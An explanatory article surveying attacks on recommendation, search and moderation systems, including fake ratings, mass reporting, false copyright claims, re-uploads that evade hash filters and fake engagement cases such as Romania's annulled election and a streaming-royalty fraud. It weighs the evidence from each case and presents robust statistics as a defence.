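# Attacks on recommendation, search and moderation algorithms, and robust statistics as a defence

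## Why ranking and moderation systems can be manipulated

Social networks, online shops and search engines hold far more material than anyone could look through, so software decides what each person sees and helps decide what a platform takes down. It relies on signals, which are user actions or page features that an algorithm counts, such as likes, star ratings, views, links from other websites and abuse reports. Almost anyone can send most of these signals with little effort, and a like doesn't show why somebody gave it. A seller can pay strangers to praise a product, and a group with a grudge can report a video that breaks no rule.

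Researchers have studied such attacks on recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders content or products for each user, since the early 2000s. Many defences use spam filters or identity checks to try to keep false signals out. Robust statistics, which dates from the 1960s, is the study of how to summarise data so that false data does limited harm, on the assumption that some will get through.

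### One post, from upload to removal

Suppose somebody uploads a TikTok video accusing a company of selling unsafe phone chargers. Automated checks first examine its keywords, images, title, description and audio, among other things, according to TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to California's attorney general. If they find nothing, the video goes live. If they find a possible violation, the software removes the video when confidence is high and otherwise sends it to a human moderator. In 2024, according to the filing, over 96% of the content that automation removed came down before anyone had viewed it.

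A video that goes live then has to compete for attention. X (2026) has published code for its "For You" feed, which shows how such a competition works. The software first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the viewer follows and some from the whole platform, where a model searches for posts that resemble what the viewer has engaged with before. A second model estimates the probability that this viewer will take each of fifteen actions on each candidate. The actions include liking, replying, sharing, blocking the author and reporting the post. The basic score is a weighted sum:

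score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. After adjustments, such as one to stop a single author from filling the feed, a final filter removes spam, violence and deleted material from the highest-scoring posts.

A rare signal can change a post's score a lot if it has a large weight. In an invented example, a like counts +1 and a report counts −20. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. If the estimated chance of a report rises to 0.6%, the score falls to −0.02, even though the viewer is just as likely to enjoy the post.

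A fake like affects this sum only indirectly, through the model, which was trained on past behaviour. According to *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, the model learned that posts that attract many likes, replies or reposts may interest other people too. Bought engagement therefore gives the model false evidence about what people like.

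If the accusation also appears on a public web page, a search engine can copy that page into its index. When somebody searches for the company's name, the engine ranks the matching pages using signals such as the words on each page and the links that point to it. Google's original method, PageRank, treated each link as a vote and gave more weight to votes from pages that had received many themselves. The company may be unable to change the page containing the accusation, but it can arrange links to pages it would rather people saw.

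A platform can still remove a post after publishing it. TikTok sends some videos with high view counts back to human moderators and also reviews videos that users report. A moderator who finds a problem can take the video down or leave it up but bar it from the recommendation feed, and the uploader can appeal. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, orders its queue for human review by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

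Whether a large number of reports changes the verdict is disputed. In response to an article about paid mass reporting, TikTok (2026) wrote that it acts on rule violations, not on the number of reports. It also said it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025, but that figure includes only the mistakes it later corrected. Even if the number of reports does not affect the verdict, a false report can send a harmless video to a moderator, who will sometimes misjudge it.

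### How a few ratings can fix a score

Many recommenders have to guess what someone would think of an item they haven't tried. One standard method, matrix factorisation, learns a set of numbers for each user and each item and combines them to predict ratings. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, described the version that helped them in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. These models typically use 20 to 100 numbers per user and item, but the weakness is visible with only one each.

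In the table below, the learned numbers are in brackets. The predicted rating is 3 (the middle of the scale) plus the user's number times the film's number.

| User | Action film (+2) | Romance (−2) | New film (?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (+1) | 5 | 1 | – |
| Ben (+1) | 5 | 1 | – |
| Chloe (−1) | 1 | 5 | – |
| Dev (−1) | 1 | – | – |
| Fake account (+1) | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Dev has not seen the romance. The model predicts a rating of 3 + (−1 × −2) = 5, which is sensible because Dev's one rating matches Chloe's taste. The new film's only rating is five stars, from a fake account that first copied Ana's and Ben's ratings. The number +2 fits this rating exactly, so the model now predicts that Ana and Ben will give the film 5 and that Chloe and Dev will give it 1. The attacker chose which users would get a high prediction by choosing whose ratings to copy.

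Real systems soften this effect by penalising large learned numbers, a technique called regularisation. Suppose *n* fake accounts like the one in the table all give the film five stars, and everyone else's numbers stay fixed. The model chooses the film's number *q* to minimise *n*(2 − *q*)² + λ*q*², where λ sets the strength of the penalty, which gives *q* = 2*n*/(*n* + λ). With λ = 1, one fake account raises Ana's predicted rating from 3 to 4, and four raise it to 4.6. If the film also has 100 honest two-star ratings from people who share Ana's taste, one fake account raises her predicted rating only from 2.01 to 2.04, about a thirtieth of the increase it caused when the film had no honest ratings.

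This matters because most online items have few ratings. Hoang (2023), in *Secure statistics for collaborative algorithmic governance*, points out that most items on the web never receive a review. Replacing the average with the median, the middle value of a sorted list, does not protect an item whose only vote is malicious, since the median is then that vote. Attackers also tend to gain most from promoting new items. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, an early experimental study of fake ratings, found that obscure films gained most from false praise under one of the two algorithms they tested.

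Koren and colleagues knew that some users might try to skew the ratings. Their model can give doubtful ratings less weight, but someone still has to work out which ratings are doubtful.

### Kinds of attack

The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates attacks on machine learning by when they happen. Poisoning corrupts the data from which a system learns. The fake account in the table is an example, and the term also covers false likes that distort a running count. Evasion alters the content given to a trained system without changing the system itself, as when somebody re-edits a banned video until a moderation filter no longer recognises it. The two attacks need different defences, because a better way of combining ratings can limit the effect of poisoning but does not help a filter that misclassifies a single altered video.

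Attacks also differ in aim. A push attack raises a chosen item, and a suppression attack, which Lam and Riedl called "nuking", lowers or removes one. Mass reporting is a suppression attack on moderation, in which many accounts complain about a post or a person to get them removed. Some attackers target no particular item and want to make everyone's recommendations worse.

*With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attack can achieve one of these goals but fail at another. The paper studies a proposed recommender that filters out posts users are likely to mark "Not Interested". One threshold, calibrated on all users' past clicks, sets how strict the filter is. Using data from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, the researchers simulated a coordinated group of 40 users, 1% of the population, who gave false "Not Interested" clicks. The clicks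 made the feed look riskier than it was, so the system tightened the filter for all users. In the worst case, a standard measure of ranking quality fell by 20% for everyone else. But the group could not make a chosen category of videos disappear, because the threshold does not depend on a video's category. The simulation recomputed only the threshold, so the result might differ on a platform that also retrained its underlying models on the false clicks.

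Honest users in the Kuaishou data press the button at an average rate of about 0.002% per user, so a small group has very few honest presses to outvote.

### Who attacks, and with what

Sellers have the most obvious motive, since a product that appears higher on the page usually sells more. Lam and Riedl note that Sony Pictures admitted in 2001 to promoting films with quotations from invented critics, and that eBay traders bought good feedback from one another. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adds rival platforms, which may profit when a competitor's recommendations get worse. Political campaigns and states may want to make a message look more popular than it is, or to make an opponent's message disappear. An extortionist can threaten a business with bad ratings, or a creator with a wave of reports, and demand money. Other attackers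 gain nothing material. Players on the games shop Steam, for example, have organised "review bombing", in which a crowd leaves negative reviews to protest against a game or its publisher, often from their own genuine accounts.

Attackers control their accounts, what they post and when they act, but few can change a platform's code. They can also rent more accounts. De Toni and colleagues cite research that priced engagement from 100 real people at $0.80 to $3.00. Attackers can time their activity to target an item while it is new and has few honest ratings.

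Wang and colleagues note that attackers usually face a black box, with little information about the model or its training data. Useful details about the system are often public, however. Film sites display average ratings, which helps a fake account imitate an ordinary viewer, and X's public code shows which actions count for or against a post. Keeping that code secret would hide this from attackers, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check how the feed works.

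### One person, many votes

Counting signals makes sense when each account represents one person who forms an opinion independently. Fake accounts violate the first condition, and creating many of them to gain influence is called a Sybil attack. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which is about peer-to-peer networks, where computers share work without anyone in charge. The paper proved that such a network cannot reliably tell many participants from one participant with many names, except under conditions that no large network meets.

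The proof shows why the obvious remedies fail. A network could require each newcomer to solve a hard puzzle, but an attacker with the computing power of 50 ordinary members can pass as 50 members. If the network tests newcomers at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer for every test and create an unlimited number of false identities. If any five members can admit a newcomer by vouching for them, five false members can admit as many more as they like.

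TikTok and X do have somebody in charge, so Douceur's result does not rule out limiting each person to one account there. It does show that a check achieves little if it is easy to pass. A phone number is a resource like computing power, and whoever holds 500 numbers can pass the check 500 times. Douceur also worked out how much this reduces a system's tolerance for false data. For example, a system that can cope with 20% false accounts can cope with only about 2% dishonest people if each of them runs ten accounts. Even a perfect identity check would not stop real people from coordinating their accounts, as the Steam players did.

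Robust estimators keep their error within a known bound when some of the data are false, whatever values the attacker picks, but only if the false share stays below a limit. For the best-known estimators, that limit is at most one half.

Such a bound is unusual in the field. NIST observes that most defences for machine learning are empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they appear to work, and a new attack can defeat them.

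### What different kinds of evidence can show

A case report, such as Sony's admission, can prove that an attack happened, but it cannot show how common such attacks are, because only attacks that someone noticed or confessed to come to light.

Measurements of live platforms cover more ground, but they can only count the manipulation that is detected. TikTok states that it prevented over 2 billion spam accounts from being created, a figure that leaves out every account its filters missed. A long-standing user of MovieLens, Lam and Riedl's own film recommender, was convinced that people were faking ratings for new films. Lam and Riedl looked hard and found no evidence, which could mean that there was no attack or that the attackers were careful.

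Experiments can isolate cause and effect because the researcher knows exactly which ratings are false. Their results apply to a real platform only as far as the simulated one resembles it, and commercial platforms rarely let outsiders check. Theorems hold for every attack that fits their assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but their guarantees no longer apply when an assumption fails, for example when false accounts outnumber honest ones. A deployed system shows that a defence can run with real users and real data, but if nobody has seriously tried to break it, its record is weak evidence of how well it would resist an attack.

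## Case reports of attacks on content moderation

*How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?* (Zhang, Xu and Liu, 2024) gives the most detailed account of mass reporting. In the summer of 2022, the researchers spent three months observing a county-level internet office that practised it in a large city in eastern China, and they interviewed 42 current and former staff. National regulators in Beijing have direct leverage over social media companies, but the county office had seven employees and no power to order anything removed, so its staff used the same "Report" button as everybody else.

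At first their reports often failed. Platforms depend on what users post and are reluctant to delete it without a reason, and many of the county's complaints were about trivia, such as videos of teenagers smoking at school or jokes about the new mayor's clothes. Platforms also gave less weight to accounts that kept filing baseless reports. In response, the office set up a chat group of nearly 100 people, most of them on loan from other government departments, who all reported the same post within a short time. Fresh accounts worked best because they had no history of bad reports, and the staff were keen to use the researchers' accounts. Douceur's point about identity checks also applies to penalising accounts, which achieves little if an attacker can easily find another one.

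According to the office's own summary, the team reported 301 posts in one week and the platforms removed 286 (95%). Zhang and colleagues write that such rates were typical of what they saw. The figure should be treated with some caution because the staff were under pressure to look effective, but team members also had to submit screenshots of the platforms' replies.

It is less clear why the posts came down. One officer told the researchers that companies facing a burst of reports delete the post without reviewing it, whatever reason the reporters give. Zhang and colleagues think the burst alerts an algorithm, and software or a human moderator then decides. Neither they nor the officer could see the platforms' systems. The researchers also partly credit the office's connections with the companies, and Chinese platforms may be quicker than others to delete anything that could cause trouble.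 A fair test would have compared these posts with similar ones that only one person reported. The closest available comparison is with the office's earlier failures, for which the researchers give no figures.

### Mass reporting for profit

Kayser-Bril's *The Insta-mafia* (2021), an investigation for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, describes a few dozen teenagers who abused Instagram's reporting system to make money. Judging by their Arabic, they lived mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia. With free scripts and several Instagram accounts, each could report a user hundreds of times in a few clicks. A 16-year-old in the group said that after Instagram suspended an account, he convinced the company that he was the rightful owner. The account then sold for $20 to $50.

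Kayser-Bril had been monitoring the group's messages and found a Dutch teenager with over 20,000 followers among its targets. Her account was gone two days after AlgorithmWatch spoke to her. Most victims can only guess that somebody reported them, but in this case the threat was on record before the account disappeared, so mass reporting is the most likely cause, though only Instagram's records could confirm it. Facebook, Instagram's owner, declined to answer detailed questions on the record, but said that it did not allow people to abuse its reporting systems and had invested in technology to detect coordinated reports.

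A second group, in Pakistan, had political and religious targets. Kayser-Bril counted about 400 of them in forty countries, including Ahmadi Muslims, Baloch and Pashtun separatists, atheists, journalists and feminists. The list proves the group's intent but gives little evidence of its results. An atheist in Belfast who was on the list could not find out whether the group had reported him, because Facebook did not tell people about reports against them. Facebook did confirm that such groups existed. According to Grossman, Giles and colleagues (2021), in August 2020 it suspended a Pakistani network that reported critics of Islam and of the government in bulk. Their Stanford University report, *The New Copyright Trolls*, is mainly about a later case in Tanzania.

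Meta, formerly Facebook, made its clearest admission after the US newsroom ProPublica investigated a man who took down Instagram accounts for hire. A spokesperson acknowledged that the operation had some short-term success in getting accounts removed by abusing systems meant to enforce the rules, and said Meta had dealt with those cases and taken down dozens of linked accounts. According to a summary by the US criminal justice association NCJA, the spokesperson added that the operation most often conned people by pretending it could ban and restore accounts. Meta had no obvious reason to invent the successes, so the admission is good evidence that abuse of its enforcement systems sometimes worked. It does not show that the number of reports caused the removals, because someone could also abuse those systems with a single convincing complaint.

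### Allegations against TikTok

TikTok has made no comparable admission. In 2021 it said that mass reporting led neither to automatic removal nor to "a greater likelihood of removal". For *'I need my girlfriend off TikTok'* (2021), the Los Angeles Times put that claim to people who wrote or used mass-reporting tools, and got conflicting answers. One programmer, who described himself as a 14-year-old from Denmark, said his tool worked only on videos that broke the rules. A Saudi programmer thought that, at worst, TikTok would block an innocent user from posting and lift the block within minutes. But another programmer said his tool had deleted harmless videos until TikTok fixed a bug, and a user of a different tool said it could take down almost anything that was not "insanely popular".

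Two academics who looked at some of the tools thought they might have worked, at least when new or with a lot of manual effort. Neither could say what TikTok did with the reports.

The newspaper's best-documented victim was Allen Polyakov, a gamer. TikTok kept removing videos of him playing Fortnite, citing nudity or sexual activity. He won most of his appeals, which shows that TikTok had removed harmless videos. People also boasted in his live streams that they had got his videos taken down. The boasts support his suspicion of mass reporting, but an automated filter could have made the same mistakes, and trolls sometimes take credit for things they did not do. Winning the appeals did not undo the damage, because they took 48 to 72 hours and the trend a video belonged to might have passed by then.

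*When AI moderation becomes a weapon* (Sugebo, 2026) describes similar complaints from Ethiopia. In March 2026, Adonay Berhane, the country's most-followed TikTok creator with 5.4 million followers, posted what he said might be his last video, after TikTok had found a wave of violations and removed much of his content. He and other creators blamed coordinated reports. Some also described a market in which anyone could buy reports, comments and account suspensions.

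TikTok replied that the article offered no concrete evidence of mass-reporting services beyond "a few anecdotal opinions". Sugebo had also written that the allegations about a market needed verification, so the two sides disagree less on that point than their tone suggests. There is better evidence for the removals than for mass reporting as their cause. Sugebo argues that automated moderation handles Amharic, Tigrinya and Afaan Oromo badly because there is little training data in those languages. If so, the software could produce waves of mistaken removals without an attacker. Something similar seems to have happened elsewhere. The OECD's *Instagram AI Moderation Triggers Mass Account Bans and User Outcry* (2025), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, describes thousands of mistaken bans and suspensions and attributes them to automated moderation.

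Coordinated reports can also be made in good faith. Global Voices' *The murder of a young girl in Ethiopia* (2024) describes TikTok users who organised reporting campaigns against a man after he posted videos attacking the murdered child and her mother. A platform that discarded all coordinated reports would have discarded these users' reports too.

### How reports can matter without deciding the verdict

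Even if TikTok's moderators ignore the number of reports, as the company says, mass reporting can still get harmless videos removed by sending more of them to review. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose moderators wrongly remove 2% of the harmless videos they review. An attacker who reports all 200 harmless videos on an account can expect to get about four of them removed, and many platforms suspend accounts for repeated violations. If new reports could also send the same video back for another independent review, ten reviews would raise its chance of removal to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. A platform can limit repeat reviews by refusing to reopen cases it has already decided.

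How Facebook handled a user's report has depended on when it arrived and which category the user picked. In March 2019 a white supremacist livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which he murdered 51 people. Rosen (2019), in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, explained that Facebook gave faster review to reports about live videos and to reports of suicide in recently live videos. The first report of the attack arrived 12 minutes after the broadcast ended and gave a reason other than suicide, so it went through other procedures.

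Other evidence suggests that reports often have little effect. Capital Ethiopia's *Research Finds Amharic Language Used to Evade TikTok Moderation* (2025) covers a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism, which found 134 comments that used Amharic to hide hate speech from TikTok's filters. The researchers reported 16 comments, and TikTok removed or limited only five. From April 2023 to February 2024, Meta's Threads took an average of 2.5 days to respond to reports of terrorism and violent extremism, and Reddit took 1.3 days, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. These delays cast doubt on the idea that any report brings instant deletion, but the figures don't show how platforms respond when hundreds of reports arrive at once.

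Platforms that count reports cannot protect the count from manipulation by taking an average or a median, because people who think a video is harmless do not file reports. The platforms can instead send the video to a careful reviewer, and the outcome then depends on how often the reviewer is wrong.

TikTok's restoration rate of under 5% is not enough to answer that question, because it covers removals of every kind and could be low even if the error rate for mass-reported videos were high. If such videos made up 1% of all removals and TikTok later restored half of them, they would add only half a percentage point to the overall rate.

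Appeals do not catch every mistake either. In July 2026, the technology site Notebookcheck described several disputed Meta account deletions, drawing on reporting by The New York Times. One of the accounts belonged to Camille Hanson, who taught English to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta cited its fraud rules but never said which post had broken them. It rejected her appeal after a week and allowed no further review. Nothing in the article suggests mass reporting, but if the deletion was a mistake, a figure like TikTok's would not include it.

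### False copyright claims

A single person can get material removed by filing a copyright complaint. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a platform can avoid liability for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material after a proper notice. This gives the platform a reason to remove material before examining the claim.

In December 2021 Twitter announced that it had suspended 268 accounts that supported the Tanzanian government and filed copyright complaints against activists. Grossman and colleagues report that the operators copied text or images from the activists' tweets to websites, changed the dates so that the copies looked older than the originals, and used fake accounts to complain that the activists had stolen the material. Twitter suspended at least two of the activists' accounts and later reinstated both.

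Activists who contested a complaint also risked being identified. In the BBC's *Tanzania 'using Twitter's copyright policy to silence activists'* (2020), an anonymous activist called Kigogo said that after the suspension Twitter asked for personal information, including an address and phone number, which it would pass to the complainant. Kigogo said the aim was to unmask the account's owner. The digital rights group Access Now said its helpline had heard of hundreds of such takedown demands against Tanzanian activists before the country's 2020 election.

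This case has the strongest evidence, because Twitter could see the accounts behind the complaints and concluded that they were abusive. It is less certain who paid for the operation. The accounts supported the government, but that does not prove that the government ran them. Twitter found that many of the accounts posing as Africans had previously posed as Russians, which suggested that the organisers had hired help in a Russian-speaking country.

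The tactic is still in use. Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists' pages through false copyright claims* (2026) describes volunteers whose pages Meta suspended almost immediately after the pages collected several copyright strikes. One claim concerned a photograph of Bhutan's prime minister visiting Bangladesh and came from an email address that mocked the archivists' page. The investigators concluded that people were apparently inventing email accounts to file complaints.

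AI has made false notices easier to write. Automattic, which owns WordPress.com, says in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that a single copyright-monitoring company sent it 838 unusable reports between July and December 2025. The monitoring company was using AI to generate large volumes of notices about material that Automattic did not host. Automattic suspects that the monitoring company's clients pay for each report, whether or not it is valid. These notices could not get anyone's material removed, but they took up staff time needed for real complaints.

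Robust statistics is little help against this kind of attack because, if one notice is enough to remove a post, there is no pool of votes from which to discount the false ones. Platforms can instead check the evidence before acting, for example by looking for an independent record of when a supposed original first appeared online.

### Re-uploading a banned video

Evasion attacks do the opposite and keep forbidden material online. Fewer than 200 people watched the Christchurch attack live on Facebook, and the original video had about 4,000 views before the company removed it, but by then somebody had made a copy. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that Facebook removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack over the next 24 hours. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload and, by Rosen's figures, took down about 300,000 others after they had gone online. So about one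 in five of the copies that Facebook found had got past its upload filter, and the number it missed entirely is unknown.

The filter compared each upload with videos that Facebook had already banned. The simplest way is to compute a short code, called a hash, from the exact contents of each file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so even a trivial edit defeats the match. Perceptual hashing, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains, starts from a simplified version of the picture, so that small edits leave the code unchanged. One basic method shrinks a frame to an 8 × 8 grid and records whether each square is lighter or darker than the average. This gives a 64-bit code (a string of ones and zeros), and two frames match if their codes differ in no more than a chosen number of bits.

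Saving a video at lower quality might change two of the 64 bits. Filming a television with a phone adds a border, tilts the picture and alters the light, which might change 20. A platform could catch the phone copy by allowing 20 differences, but this would also produce more false matches. If the bits of unrelated frames agreed only by chance, two such frames would differ in 10 bits or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons, and in 20 or fewer about once in 540. Real pictures have more in common than random bits do, so the true rate of false matches would be higher. Platforms use longer codes and better methods, but they face the same trade-off between missing altered copies and blocking unrelated videos.

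Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the attack video. Rosen wrote that a core group kept uploading edited copies designed to beat the filter, but that many other people defeated it by accident. Some filmed their screens or recorded television coverage, and websites re-cut the footage to attract visitors. Facebook turned to matching the soundtrack, which often survived when the picture had changed too much to match.

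Matching has improved since then but still misses many altered copies. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested openly available methods with the threshold set to allow about one false match in 10 million comparisons. The best detectors recognised 75.5% of altered images. Platforms' private systems may do better, and the mixture of edits tested may be harder or easier to match than the edits people actually use. The paper also cites earlier work in which attackers made images with the same hash as a chosen target. In principle, an attacker could use this to suppress a harmless picture by tricking a platform into banning a hash that matches it.

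Even a rate of one false match in 10 million comparisons can produce many false matches, because a platform may compare each upload with a very large database. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs a shared database. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), it held about 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2025, and 90,772 of the hashes carried the Christchurch label. At Kazempourradi and colleagues' error rate, comparing an innocent upload with 408,000 items would produce a false match about once in 25 uploads. This helps to explain why a match in GIFCT's system does not automatically lead to removal. Each member decides what to do, and in GIFCT's example the platform sends the match to a human reviewer.

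Some platforms have used weaker matching than the technology allows. Google told eSafety that, between April 2023 and February 2024, YouTube's hash matching for terrorist material detected only exact copies. It would have missed every re-edited version of the Christchurch attack video, though YouTube had other ways to find such videos. X, a founding member of GIFCT, left in 2025 to concentrate on its own safety work.

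Footage of the Christchurch attack still circulates. Tell MAMA, a British group that monitors anti-Muslim hatred, found a neo-Nazi account on X that shared the attack in 2025 and again in 2026, remade to look like a video game. This changes almost every pixel, so image matching would probably fail. In New Zealand, Christchurch material made up 32% of the 656 links that investigators received in 2025, down from 38% in 2024, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' *92% of violent extremist content removed following DIA intervention, new report shows* (2026). These referrals depend on what people notice and choose to report, so the fall does not show that the footage has become rarer.

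### What the cases leave out

Failed attacks are especially unlikely to become public, because someone whose video survives a thousand reports may never learn of them. If 1,000 campaigns brought down 50 accounts, journalists would hear from some of the 50 owners and hardly ever from the other 950. Attackers add to this bias, because the Instagram group advertised its successes and anyone selling takedowns has a reason to exaggerate.

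Asking users does not easily solve the problem. Kayser-Bril surveyed 75 Facebook users in Britain, and 21 said the platform had blocked or suspended them at some point. The sample was not representative, and a blocked user usually cannot tell whether the cause was a false report, a software error or a real violation.

Two of the sources record failed attempts to have content removed. The Chinese office's summary includes the 15 posts that stayed up, and Automattic counted the notices it could not act on. But Zhang and colleagues, who worked alongside the attackers, could not see how the platforms made their decisions. Automattic saw the notices but had to guess at the sender's motives. Sarah T. Roberts, who studies content moderation at UCLA, told the Los Angeles Times that companies often treat the details of how moderators apply the rules as proprietary. To test TikTok's claim properly,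 a researcher would need the company's records of how often it removes harmless videos after one report and after a hundred.

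## Investigations and measurements of fake engagement

Outsiders can study fake engagement without the platform's help because anyone can see how many likes and views a post has, or how many followers an account has, whereas usually only the platform can see who reported a post. They usually find that a group of accounts behaved suspiciously. It takes more evidence to show that an algorithm responded by showing the content to more people, and still more to show that those people then voted, bought or believed differently.

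### TikTok and Romania's annulled election

In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an independent whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had campaigned mainly on TikTok. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that Romanian authorities then sent the European Commission classified documents about massive disinformation campaigns on the platform, which bot networks had allegedly helped amplify. According to intelligence files that Romania's president declassified, about 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one TikTok user paid about $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu.

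On 6 December, two days before the run-off, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election. It held that the manipulation of voters, the abuse of social media algorithms and undeclared campaign spending had tainted the whole process. Georgescu had declared no spending. The court relied on the intelligence files and did not estimate how many votes the campaign had changed. Undeclared spending can make an election unfair even if it doesn't change the result, so the court could annul the vote without measuring the effect of TikTok's algorithm.

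In a report published in April 2025, TikTok made the narrower claim that it had removed six covert influence networks in 2024 that specifically targeted Romanians. This is good evidence of fake activity, because TikTok can see account data that outsiders can't and had no obvious reason to invent the networks. But the total covers the whole year and doesn't show how much of Georgescu's audience the networks brought him.

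In December 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over the Romanian election under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as election interference. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in October 2026 that the aim was not to decide who should have won. Almost two years into the case, DailyBusiness.ro reports, the Commission was still asking TikTok for a lot of evidence and expected to get more from other European elections. TikTok could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In November 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed broke the same law, but according to EUalive's *EU accuses TikTok of pushing users into harmful 'rabbit holes'*, that finding concerns harmful content, so it does not resolve the Romanian case.

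There is good evidence that fake accounts targeted Romanians, but no public proof that they caused TikTok's algorithm to promote Georgescu. The paid promoters make the cause harder to identify, because someone with a real following can attract genuine likes. An algorithm that responds to those likes is working as designed, even if the promoter hid the payment. The gap between the polls and the result shows only that the polls missed something. TikTok could get closer to an answer by recalculating its rankings without the suspicious accounts, but it would still have to guess how real users would have reacted to a different feed.

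### Inflated views before the 2026 US midterms

In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fake posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates. According to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), AI-made clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher attacking Democrats began to appear on X in early September, and scores of other clips falsely accused candidates of corruption. In its subheading, reproduced in Drudge Retort's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts on Fake Videos Ahead of US Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg attributed the views to Matryoshka, a state-backed campaign, and said they created an illusion of popularity.

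If most of a clip's views are fake, its view count is a poor measure of how many people saw it. If bots supplied 950,000 of a clip's million views, at most 50,000 people saw it. The million views therefore don't prove that the campaign behind the clip succeeded.

A high count also does not show that X recommended the clip, because a bot could raise the public counter without changing the predictions that X uses to rank posts. The number could still influence people directly, since viewers may take a popular clip more seriously and journalists may think it worth covering. Bloomberg's phrase "illusion of popularity" describes how the posts looked, which is easier to establish than what viewers believed. *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026) describes the wider aim of such operations as stoking mistrust in Western elections. Such an effect would be even harder to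 measure than a change in votes, because many other things affect trust in elections.

### Streams that nobody heard

In the best-documented case of fake engagement, Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used bots from about 2017 to 2024 to play songs he owned on Spotify, Amazon Music, Apple Music and YouTube Music and collect the royalties. The indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024), quotes an email in which he estimated the income. He had 1,040 bot accounts, each of which could play about 636 songs a day if it ran around the clock. At half a cent per stream, that came to about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year.

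Streaming services pay a share of their revenue into a common pool and divide it in proportion to streams. Suppose a pool of $1 million covers 199 million honest streams, and a fraudster adds a million fake ones. The fraudster collects $5,000. An artist with two million honest streams receives $10,000 instead of $10,050, a loss too small for the artist to notice.

Smith's main difficulty was that the services looked for songs with suspiciously high play counts. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he told a collaborator in 2019, so he needed far more songs than he could write. The head of an AI music company supplied hundreds of thousands, so each received only a small number of plays. A defence that examines one song at a time would find little evidence of fraud.

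The scheme ran for years after the first warnings. A distributor told Smith in March 2018 that one of his songs fitted a pattern linked to streaming abuse, and in October, after several services had complained, it said it planned to remove his music. In 2019 a streaming service concluded that he was committing fraud. He denied the accusations and carried on. According to the Tom's Hardware article *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs*, his songs had 80.9 million bot streams on YouTube Music in April 2023, nearly nine times the number of streams for Taylor Swift's entire catalogue.

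Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026, and on 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, as the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) announced. His plea and emails leave no doubt that the activity was fake. The algorithm it affected was the formula that divides royalties, not one that recommends music. The indictment does not allege that the bots brought him real listeners, and he had reason to avoid attention.

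*Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that Smith's lawyers argued at sentencing that the scam had not really affected any artists or songwriters. Prosecutors and industry groups disagreed. The way the pool works supports their view, because money paid for fake streams is not available for real ones. The exact loss is less certain. The indictment alleged that Smith took more than $10 million, while he agreed to return $8 million, and some of what he took went back to the streaming services as subscription fees for the bots.

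By Smith's estimate, each account earned about $95 a month, far more than a subscription costs. If each subscriber's fee had gone only to the artists that subscriber played, no account could have earned more than it paid, and the fraud would have been unprofitable even if nobody had identified the bots. Several statistical defences against false ratings are also based on limiting how much one account can influence a result.

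### Counting fakes across a platform

Some researchers have tried to measure how common fake engagement is by searching a platform's public data for patterns that real users rarely produce.

Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, studied attacks on the trending topics list of Twitter, now X. The attackers used many accounts to post the same keyword among random dictionary words at almost the same time, and deleted the posts soon afterwards. Deleting the posts removed evidence of the attack but did not stop the keyword from trending, because Twitter's algorithm ignored deletions. Many of the accounts belonged to real people whose login details had been stolen, and who could easily miss a post that existed for only a few minutes.

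The researchers found the deleted posts in an archive containing a random 1% of all tweets. They identified more than 19,000 fake trends and 108,000 accounts that had taken part. Most of the attacks were in Turkey, where fake trends made up nearly half of the daily top five trends. This is stronger evidence than most that fake engagement affects algorithms, because the trends list is itself the algorithm's output. The study could not measure what readers did after seeing a fake trend.

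These totals are probably too low. A 1% sample would include, on average, one post from an attack of 100 posts, and would miss the attack entirely about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The researchers also searched for the random-word pattern, so they would have missed attackers who wrote ordinary sentences.

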